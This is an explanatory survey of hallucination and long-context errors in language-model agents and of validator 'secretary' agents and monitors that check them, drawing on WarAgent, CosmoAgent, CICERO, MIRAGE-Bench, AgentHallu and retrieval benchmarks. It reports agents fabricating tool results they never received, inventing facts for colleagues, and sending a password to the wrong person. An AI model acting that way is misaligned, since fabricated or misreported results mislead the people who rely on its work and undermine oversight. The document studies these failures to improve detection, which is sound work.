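# Hallucination and long-context errors in language-model agents, and the validator agents that check their actions

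## Language-model agents and the secretary agent that checks them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. The model receives a description of a situation and chooses an action, the other program carries out the action, and the model receives the result as text before choosing again. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take, along with the inputs each one requires. Many agents write their actions as tool calls, which are structured requests that a program can execute. For example, an agent that books travel would name a booking function and fill in a date and a passenger. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, and its context window is the most text it can take. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations on one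 task. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and respond to one another.

Language-model agents sometimes act on information that their instructions and observations don't support, an error called hallucination. They also lose track of facts and rules as a task's text grows longer. One remedy is a validator, an ordinary program or a second model that checks an action or result and returns a verdict. A validator that belongs to one agent and reviews its proposals before they take effect is a secretary agent. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear early example in WarAgent, a simulation of the diplomacy that led to the world wars.

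### WarAgent and its secretary

In WarAgent, language models play countries in simulations of the First World War, the outbreak of the Second World War and the Warring States period in ancient China. The First World War version has eight countries: Britain, France, the German Empire, Austria-Hungary, Russia, Serbia, the United States and the Ottoman Empire. Each country agent starts from a written profile of its leadership, military, resources, history, policy and public morale, and the trigger is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. The models' training text describes the real war at length, so the researchers disguised the names to encourage the agents to reason from the profiles rather than recite what happened. Britain became "Country B" and Alsace-Lorraine became "two iron mines".

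Each country chooses from a short list of actions. It can wait, mobilize its army, declare war or send a message. It can also enter military alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements, each of which has its own actions for proposing, accepting, rejecting, publishing and betraying. Every action has three properties. The first determines who learns of it, so all countries see a published alliance but only the target sees a request for one. The second determines the input, so "Declare War" needs only the names of the target countries, while "Present Peace Agreement" also needs the wording of the agreement. The third is whether the action calls for a reply.

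Play proceeds in rounds, with all countries acting at once. Each country agent follows a series of prompts to identify potential allies, then potential enemies, then recommend actions, and finally sum up its position. The result is a plan, such as requesting an alliance with Britain and opening a dialogue with Austria-Hungary. The plan goes to the country's secretary agent before any other country sees it.

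The secretary compares the plan with the action space, checking that each action exists under the name given and that its inputs have the right form. Then it checks basic logic. Hua and colleagues give the example of Austria-Hungary accepting a military alliance from Britain when Britain never asked for one. "Accept Military Alliance" is a real action and Britain is a valid country, so a check of form alone would not catch this error. The action fails a precondition, something that must be true before the action is allowed. To test for this, the secretary needs a record of what has happened in the game so far.

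If the secretary finds a fault, it suggests changes and the country agent revises the plan. The two can exchange revisions at most four times. If they still have not agreed, the secretary amends the plan itself.

Under this rule, every round ends with a plan, but nobody reviews the last edit. The secretary converses in ordinary language, so it is presumably a language model too and can make the same mistakes as the agent it supervises. If it misreads the situation and keeps to that reading for four exchanges, its error becomes the country's action. Hua and colleagues do not print the secretary's instructions, so it is unclear how it decides what to change.

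They justify the secretary by citing language models' tendency to hallucinate and to reason imperfectly, particularly in long contexts. They support this claim with two papers from 2023. *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, examines how language models use long inputs. *Can You Follow Me?*, by Chenghao Yang and Allyson Ettinger, tests whether ChatGPT can keep track of a situation as it changes. Both papers support the claim that models have these problems, but neither tests a secretary or anything like one, so separate evidence is needed to show that a secretary helps.

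### The Board and the Stick

WarAgent has a second defence against long contexts. Its eight countries write to one another every round, and Hua and colleagues feared that the accumulated messages would overwhelm the agents and make them lose track of the conversation. They therefore replaced most of the message history with two compact records.

The Board records whether each pair of countries is at war or has a military alliance, a non-intervention treaty or a peace agreement. The Stick records a country's internal state, which in the experiments is only whether it has mobilized. The researchers left internal stability and readiness for war to future work. Each country has its own copy of both, containing only public events and those directed at it, so no agent has a complete view.

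Before the model produces an output, a small rule-based function turns the Board and the Stick into a paragraph of plain sentences, such as "Russia and Serbia have formed a military alliance." The context for the new round contains this paragraph, the messages from the previous round, and a list of the country's own past actions, but no older messages. Hua and colleagues describe the effect as reducing a multi-turn conversation to a single turn.

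A record like the Board protects only the kinds of information its designers included. As described, the Board has a symbol for an alliance but none for a request that is still waiting for an answer. A request from two rounds ago would remain in the sender's list of actions but might not appear anywhere in the recipient's context. This is a problem because the secretary's model case, refusing an acceptance that answers no request, depends on knowing which requests are pending.

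### Errors in the published run

Hua and colleagues print the complete list of actions from one five-round run of the First World War simulation, so readers can check the secretary's work by hand. In round 5, France accepts a military alliance from Russia, although Russia had not requested one in any earlier round. France had sent its own request to Russia in round 3 and seems to have confused who asked whom. This is the same error as in the Austria-Hungary example, and it appears in the finished list.

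Russia also publishes a military alliance with the United States in round 4 but accepts that alliance only in round 5. Austria-Hungary and Britain both declare war without ever mobilizing, although the description of the action space calls mobilization a required step before engaging in war. The designers may have meant that a country must mobilize before fighting, not before declaring war, but if the rule did apply to declarations, the Stick held the one entry needed to enforce it.

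The oddest case is in the messages between Britain and Russia. In round 3, Britain writes that it expects Russia to respect "the non-intervention treaty", but the list contains no such treaty between the two countries, nor any request for one. Britain might have meant its treaty with Austria-Hungary. In round 4, though, Britain refers to "our non-intervention treaty", and Russia promises to honour it. In round 5, Russia agrees to a meeting to discuss this treaty, which neither agent made. Every one of these messages is a properly formed "Send Message" action, so a check of action names and inputs would not find the false claim in the free text.

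A single run is not enough to estimate the secretary's error rate. The printed list does not show which proposals had already been corrected, so the secretary may have stopped many more mistakes than it missed. But it did make false accepts in this run, meaning it approved wrong actions (refusing a correct action is a false reject). A short program with a list of open requests could also have settled the France case.

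### What the accuracy scores measure

For their main results, Hua and colleagues ran the simulation seven times with each of three models and compared the state of the world at round 6 with the historical record. They scored war declarations with the Jaccard index, a standard measure of the overlap between two sets:

J(S, H) = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|

Here S is the set of pairs of countries at war in the simulation, and H is the set in the historical record. The score is the number of pairs found in both sets divided by the number found in either. The historical set for 1914 has five pairs, so a run that reproduced four of them and added two wrong ones would score 4/7, or about 57%. The researchers scored mobilization in the same way. For alliances, they measured how closely the simulated division of countries into blocs matched the historical one. The averages for the First World War were as follows.

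| Model | Alliances | War declarations | Mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 54.6% | 92.1% |
| Claude-2 | 60.7% | 16.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 7.8% | 78.1% |

All three models date from 2023 and are several generations behind those of 2026, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the kind of failure behind the low scores is still useful to know. In the runs with Claude-2 and GPT-3.5, Hua and colleagues found nearly random war declarations, such as Britain's on France and France's on Russia. They attribute this to the models' inability to work out that the enemy of an enemy is a likely ally.

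The secretary was part of the design for all three models, but its rules permitted these senseless moves. "Declare War" is in the action space, France is a valid target, and the declaration needs nobody's consent. A secretary of this kind checks whether an action is admissible and leaves the country agent to judge whether it is a good idea. Replacing the weaker model with GPT-4 improved that judgement considerably, which the secretary's two checks could not have done.

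The scores also don't show how many errors the agents made, because they measure resemblance to history. A reasonable decision that no government took in 1914 counts against a run. So does Britain's declaration of war on Germany, which the historical set omits even though Britain made it on 4 August, the last day of the researchers' chosen period. In another experiment, the researchers restored the real country names and told the agents to replicate the historical record. GPT-4's alliance score rose to 97.4%, but its score for war declarations fell to 14.2% because the agents made nearly all the declarations of the whole war within two rounds.

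Hua and colleagues report no runs without the secretary. They also do not count how often it objected to a plan, how often the country agent gave way, or how often the secretary rewrote the plan at the end of the fourth exchange. The secretary's contribution to the scores is therefore unknown. It could be large for a model that often gets action names wrong and close to zero for one that rarely does.

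### CosmoAgent

A year later, a group that shared several members with the WarAgent team applied the same idea to contact between alien civilizations. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, CosmoAgent, which also gives every agent a secretary but uses an ordinary program for part of the checking.

In each round a civilization chooses one of three policies (pacifism, militarism or isolationism) and decides how its resources will grow. There are five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. The agent supplies a 5×5 matrix, which is multiplied by the list of current resource values to give the next round's values. The rules require the matrix to be diagonal, so each resource is multiplied by its own factor. Each factor must lie between 1.0 and 2.5, and the factors must add up to no more than 9.0,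 with exceptions for particular actions. A civilization that has discovered another must also choose how to treat it, from expressing friendliness to waging a war of annihilation.

The secretary first uses a parser to extract the policy and the matrix from the agent's reply. Fixed rules then test whether the policy is one of the three allowed and whether the matrix has five rows and five columns. Next, a language model uses a long list of questions to judge whether the policy suits the civilization's situation, whether the factors respect their limits, and whether the reasons given are coherent. It answers Yes or No and gives a reason for any rejection. The decision takes effect only if it passes every check. Otherwise the civilization agent has to decide again, and after three consecutive rejections the civilization keeps its previous policy and matrix.

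To end a deadlock, WarAgent's secretary writes its own plan, which may contain a new mistake. CosmoAgent instead keeps the previous round's policy. This adds nothing untested, but the old policy can be a bad one for a civilization that has just come under attack.

One decision that Xue and colleagues print exceeds a limit that the program could have checked. A militarist civilization named Three Body reports that its military capability has fallen to zero. It mobilizes, launches a war of annihilation against Earth, and proposes the growth factors 2.5, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.2 to rebuild its forces. These add up to 9.1, above the limit of 9.0, which the mobilization rules expressly leave unchanged. The plan also cannot work, since zero multiplied by 2.5 is zero. Xue and colleagues present the decision as an example of how militarist civilizations behave, which suggests that the secretary approved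 it. In their description, the program verifies only the shape of the matrix and leaves the sum to the language model, although a program can add five numbers reliably.

Later simulations still used a program to check the format of a reply first. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which uses language-model agents to study the evolution of morality, the first layer of validation tests whether a reply is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, and contains the required fields. If the reply fails, the system sends the prompt again with information about the error, up to a fixed number of attempts. Further validation follows before an action changes the simulated world.

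Xue and colleagues, too, report no comparison of runs with and without the secretary agent. Their tables instead show how often delayed information changes a civilization's decisions.

### CICERO's message filters

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, is older than both and is the better source for measurements of a checker in this family of simulations and games. It describes CICERO, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Over 40 games against people in an online league, CICERO averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents.

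Unlike WarAgent, CICERO uses a planning algorithm to choose its moves and a language model only to write its messages. The language model bases the messages on what the researchers call intents, which are the moves that the algorithm plans for CICERO and its conversation partner. According to Meta, the system generates several candidate messages and then filters them. These filters are validators for CICERO's messages to other players, but they do not check its moves on the board.

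Experts examined unfiltered messages from 126 game situations and judged 87.3% of them consistent with the state of the game. The first filter combines 16 classifiers, programs that the researchers trained to tell real human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones. On 362 expert-labelled examples, it detected 83% of the nonsense. Bakhtin and colleagues note that a filter of this type tends to accept bland messages like "ok" and block detailed ones with precise plans, which offer more room for error, so they had to combine the classifiers carefully to avoid this.

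A second filter removes messages that would make CICERO's planned moves less likely, in order to catch those that contradict its plan. In a test on 1,013 labelled messages, it caught 65% of the contradictions and removed 24% of all messages. In the sample of 126 situations, experts had found only about 7% of messages inconsistent with the plan. If that share held in this test too, the contradictions removed would make up less than 5% of all messages, and roughly four out of five removed messages would have been sound. This is only a rough estimate because the two samples may differ, but it indicates that a checker can reject many sound messages and still miss a third of the contradictions.

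A third filter estimates how each message would affect CICERO's prospects and drops messages that give away too much, such as a warning to a player CICERO is about to attack. In 127 scenarios, experts preferred accepted messages to dropped ones 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO still occasionally sent other players messages that misdescribed the game or contradicted its plans. They suspect that opponents overlooked these errors because of the time pressure and because people make similar mistakes. Rejecting a good message did little harm, since CICERO had other candidates to choose from. In WarAgent and CosmoAgent, an agent whose proposal is rejected must produce a new one, and after a few rejections the secretary's version or the previous round's policy replaces the agent's proposal.

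## Hallucinated actions

Researchers use "hallucination" for two errors. A model can state something false about the world, such as the wrong birthday for a real person. It can also contradict its own context, as when Britain and Russia in the WarAgent run discussed a treaty that neither had made. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls a false claim about the world a factuality hallucination and a departure from the user's input a faithfulness hallucination. Other researchers call them extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations.

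Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of an intrinsic hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. A checker could catch this error by rereading the prompt, but it would need an outside source to catch a false birthday.

### Why models guess

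In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates hallucinations and that the usual way of grading models keeps post-training from removing them.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing with sorting. Suppose every plausible text is either valid or an error, with |V| valid texts and |E| errors in all. Someone mixes valid texts from the training data with an equal number of randomly chosen errors, and the task is to tell them apart. A base model can do the sorting: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

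err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that this gap is small after pretraining.

To prove this, let a be the share of all possible errors that the model sorts as valid. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a of the model's output. Let r be the share of the training data that the model sorts as errors. The model then gives a probability of at least r − δ to texts below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can come from valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must come from errors. The model's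 total error rate is therefore at least a + r − |V|/|E| − δ, and a + r is twice err_iiv because half of the mixture is valid texts and half is errors.

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can tell true dates from false ones no better than chance, so err_iiv is about one half and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv is close to zero and the formula does not predict errors.

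In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown that the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts like these should, after pretraining, be at least the fraction that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly, such as references to books and articles, so the many references that models invent need a different explanation.

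These results apply to a model that imitates its training data closely. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and post-training could in principle teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure to do so to the way standard tests are graded. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests graded this way, including SWE-bench, which sets software repair tasks for agents.

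In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala proposes penalizing wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability p that the guess is right is greater than c/(1 + c). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% sure when it is three.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Judging by accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

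The comparison illustrates the incentive but does not show how much of the difference comes from grading, because the two models also differ in other ways. Vempala describes the research as entirely theoretical.

### Actions that the context does not support

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, to the history of its actions and their results, or to its current observations. The definition refers to the agent's context because an action can't be checked against a reference work, as a birthday can. Whether an agent should click a particular button depends on the task, the steps so far and the page in front of it. An agent that presses the wrong button because it does not know the software has made a mistake, but it has not hallucinated.

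One example of unfaithfulness to instructions comes from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm where language models play the staff. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to ask the chief technology officer to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. She asked how long the inspection would take and whether it would affect other work. The agent replied that it would take one to two weeks and would affect development, although nothing in its context supported either claim. It should have said it did not know or asked the person who had assigned the task.

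An agent is unfaithful to its history when it repeats a finished step or ignores an error message. Some test cases contain a series of identical actions that have achieved nothing. A faithful agent would try something else at that point.

Unfaithfulness to observations can have serious results. In one case, an agent has to tell several employees that their passwords are invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click fails and Mike's conversation stays open. The agent proceeds as if the page had changed and sends Mark's password to Mike. In another case, an agent running on GPT-4o is told to sort a list by a column called "Company eye", which does not exist. The agent selects the "Company" column instead, although one of its available actions is to report that a task is impossible.

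Agents rarely behave the same way twice, which makes such errors hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues solved this by running agents on existing benchmarks until they reached a situation that tends to cause hallucination, then saving everything the agent received at that moment. They gave each model the same saved context and had it choose the next action. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged whether the action was faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated actions for three of the models.

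| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks something the agent cannot know | 37.1% | 32.3% | 49.6% |
| The instructions are ambiguous or misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| The history contains repeated, useless actions | 32.5% | 34.5% | 43.8% |
| The history contains errors that the agent can see | 18.5% | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| The last action had no effect | 20.5% | 38.5% | 56.4% |
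| The task requires something that does not exist | 45.7% | 59.3% | 65.0% |
| A pop-up message appears | 15.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| All situations | 29.0% | 33.9% | 43.3% |

Zhang and colleagues do not report separate rates for their three kinds of unfaithfulness, but the situations roughly correspond to them. The first two rows mainly test faithfulness to instructions, the next two test faithfulness to history, and the rest test faithfulness to observations. All three models did worst when the task required something that did not exist. In that situation, an agent should report the problem.

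The rates are much higher than you would expect in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations that cause hallucination. The models tested were also all released in 2025 or earlier. The judge, o4-mini, agreed with human annotators on only 75.6% of a sample of 160 actions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The researchers also stretch their own definition of "hallucinated" by applying it to some agents that noticed a failed click and gave up.

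MIRAGE-Bench suggests that training for conversation may cause hallucinated actions, since a chatbot can fill gaps with plausible details without doing much harm. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing, but MIRAGE-Bench tests neither explanation.

Lin and colleagues classify agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise: reasoning out a plan, executing it, perceiving the result, storing it in memory, or communicating with other agents. They divide execution hallucinations into choosing an irrelevant or nonexistent tool and calling a tool with wrong, missing or invented inputs. They identify 18 causes across the five stages, including poor tool documentation and badly compressed memories.

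The two schemes classify the password sent to Mike differently. MIRAGE-Bench counts it as unfaithful to an observation. In Lin and colleagues' scheme, it is a perception hallucination if the agent misread the page, or a memory hallucination if the agent recorded the failed click as a success. It may not be possible to tell from the log which happened. A secretary agent can use the MIRAGE-Bench classification more easily, because it can compare a proposed action with the instructions, the history and the latest observation. Lin and colleagues' scheme is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the agent, because it identifies the stage that failed.

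Lin and colleagues also use the word hallucination more broadly. Their perception hallucinations include errors caused by a distorted camera lens, even though the agent may be faithful to the distorted image it receives.

### Finding the step where a hallucination began

A hallucination early in a task can cause errors in all the steps that follow. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the step where the error began. Its 693 trajectories come from seven agent frameworks, which mostly used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They average 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a plausible but wrong answer. The paper defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. This definition includes ordinary arithmetic mistakes, so it is broader than the one in MIRAGE-Bench.

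Ten annotators labelled the trajectories with the help of drafts by language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory contained a hallucination, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. They sorted the hallucinations into five categories: planning, information retrieval, reasoning, human interaction (where a user supplies wrong information) and tool use. Tool-use hallucinations include leaving out a necessary tool call, giving a tool the wrong inputs, calling an unnecessary tool, and running conflicting tools in parallel.

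Liu and colleagues then gave the full trajectories to 13 models. The table shows how often three of them found the responsible step, compared with random guessing.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 25.4% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 9.6% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 30.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 44.9% | 57.6% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 50.7% | 43.8% | 39.7% | 7.4% |
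| Tool use | 14.6% | 19.4% | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| Overall | 41.1% | 33.4% | 32.7% | 8.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, little better than guessing. Tool use was by far the hardest category for the five proprietary models, which averaged 11.6% on it, with GPT-5 scoring below chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors are visible in the text, whereas tool-use errors often become clear only to a reader who tracks the state of the environment.

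Deciding whether a trajectory contained any hallucination was easier. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The responsible step was harder to find in longer trajectories. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of the hallucinated trajectories with up to five steps but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when the researchers showed it one step at a time and asked after each whether a hallucination had occurred, but the amount of text it had to process more than tripled. A secretary agent works similarly, reviewing each proposal before the next step exists.

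Part of the difficulty comes from how Liu and colleagues selected the trajectories. They discarded every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on both the verdict and the responsible step. This removed the easy cases, so the models would probably score higher on an ordinary sample of agents' work.

### Results from tools that never ran

An agent can also report a result without calling the tool that should have produced it. For example, it might give tomorrow's temperature in Mumbai without requesting a forecast. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often this happens with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. The weather, medical and retail tools always return the same result for the same inputs, so a program can work out what a correct run would produce.

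Gurram's validator is an ordinary program that runs four tests without using a language model. It checks that the agent called the required tools, that the inputs were right, that any changes to stored data were the intended ones, and that the values in the final answer match what the correct calls return. A run passes only if it meets every condition that applies to it.

Three people also labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect. The validator could judge 85 of these, and it agreed with the majority of the annotators on 67. Gurram checked the other 18 against the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two cases unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but their labels could still be wrong because their reference for each task was a description,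 such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that did not contain the right answer.

For 13 models, Gurram counted the runs in which the agent received no tool output but reported a result that only a tool could have supplied. Most models completed 200 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and GPT-4o completed 50 each.

| Model | Runs without a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
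| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% |

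The true rates are probably higher, because the counting rule missed about a third of the fabrications that a language-model judge identified. It rarely flagged a run that the judge labeled honest.

Much of the problem came from the program that ran the agents. Each model was supposed to write an action as text, wait for the result and then write its final answer, but the program did not stop the model after the action. Many models wrote a final answer in the same output. The program gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this setup, but in 93.5% when it used a built-in function for structured tool calls.

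The table therefore describes models in one setup and cannot be used to rank their honesty in general. It also suggests a simple fix, either stopping the model after each action or refusing any final answer that follows an action the program has not executed.

Scoring answers by keyword can count fabricated results as successes, because an invented forecast for Mumbai still mentions Mumbai. When Gurram scored Gemini 2.0 Flash by checking its answers for words from the reference description, the model appeared to succeed in 63.4% of runs. Its success rate on the same runs was 5.6% when scored by the validator.

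The same study shows that agents seldom recover from a wrong input. Gurram intercepted the first tool call in some runs and changed one input to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among runs where the altered call executed and no call was malformed, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In most of the tasks that changed from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct input. The change had little apparent effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only because that model hardly ever called a tool.

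Gurram also tried a simple monitor that withheld an answer after two failed tool calls or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers on 186 of the tasks that the validator could score. The agent had got 100 of these tasks wrong in a comparison run without the monitor, but 186 tasks chosen at random would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. The monitor reduced wrong answers mainly because it let the agent answer fewer tasks. It could not detect a result fabricated without any tool call, because it had no tool output to compare with the answer.

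## What longer contexts do to retrieval and reasoning

An agent can call the right tool, receive the right result and still act wrongly a few steps later because it does not use that result, even though the result is in its context. This error becomes more common as the context grows. Developers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, and a length of "128K" means about 128,000 tokens.

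### How a model draws on its context

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that moves information between parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. To produce its next token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, which encodes what kind of information would be useful at that point. Every token already in the context has a key, another list of numbers, and the model compares it with the query to get a match score. It then takes in information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights:

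w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the match score of token i, and the sum runs over every token in the context. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

A fact can be present in the context and contribute almost nothing. Suppose the one token that matters scores 5 points higher than each of the others. It gets about 13% of the attention weight among 1,000 other tokens, but about 0.15% among 100,000. To keep its 13% in the longer context, it would need a score another 4.6 points higher. This example exaggerates the problem, because a real model makes many such comparisons at every layer and training can make them far more selective.

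The attention weight a fact receives depends on its position as well as the context's length, because the match score depends partly on how far apart two tokens are. Distractors, passages that resemble the relevant one, match the query almost as well and take weight away from the relevant passage. A fact worded differently from the question may match poorly even though a person would see the connection at once.

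### Position, distractors and wording

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how a model's accuracy depends on where the answer appears in its context. The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It answered 56.1% correctly with no passages, slightly more than when the right passage came tenth. The effect was much weaker in Claude-1.3, whose accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1%.

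Decoder-only language models process each passage using only the text before it, so when the question comes at the end, they process the passages without having seen it. Liu and colleagues therefore tried putting the question both before and after the material. This made the models nearly perfect at looking up random codes in a long list, but it barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages.

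The pattern has also changed over time. *HELMET* (2024), a later set of tests with contexts of up to 128K tokens, found that models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will reliably use an instruction at the top of a long context.

By 2024, developers often demonstrated long context windows with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. Most models scored almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on harder tasks. Some hid several similar needles, and another scattered statements such as "X2 = X1" through the text and asked for every variable with a certain value. Others asked the model to find the most common words or to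 answer questions from a text containing many irrelevant passages.

The table shows average scores over 13 tasks for four of the models. A model's effective length is the longest context at which it still beat 85.6%, the score of the older and smaller Llama 2 7B at 4K.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
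| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9% | 94.1% | 53.7% |

The threshold is arbitrary, but only about half of the models met it at 32K, a length that all of them claimed to support.

Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of Yi-34B, an open model with a 200K context window. When the haystack consisted entirely of similar needles, the model's accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256K, and it often returned a value located near the correct one. When asked for every value stored under one name, it tended to repeat some and omit others. In one of the word-counting tasks at 128K, over 80% of its output repeated the worked example from the start of the prompt. With enough irrelevant passages, it answered questions little better than with no passages, mainly because it hallucinated. An agent that made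 these errors could look up the wrong customer or act on an incomplete list.

The needles in RULER share words with the questions, so a model can find them by matching text. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieval without these matching words. In an example from the test given in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, a model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. At 32K, 11 models scored less than half their short-text scores, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drop to attention, which has more trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long text when no words match.

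The models in these tests are old, and simple recall has since improved greatly. In *LEAPS* (2026), the open model Qwen3-30B-Think-2507 scored 100% on recall tasks at 8K tokens and 98.3% at 128K. On a harder group of tasks, its score fell from 74.7% to 26.1% over the same range. Small models still struggle when the question and the relevant text use different words. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4K to 17.2% at 32K, while its score on a question-answering task fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. A good needle-in-a-haystack score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will use its whole context well.

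### When the model finds the fact and still fails

A model may fail because it can't find a fact or because it can't use a fact it has found. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the context, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In one set of runs the model had to recite the evidence and question word for word, and in another it had to solve the problem.

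Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 out of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly when they were lengthened to 30K tokens, the same as for the short originals, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

Blank space also did harm, so the essays were not to blame. In one example, a model receives the equations x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, then 25,000 spaces, then a request for x3. It correctly works out that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it writes that it does not have the value of x2 and so cannot determine x3. Without the spaces, it answers 146.

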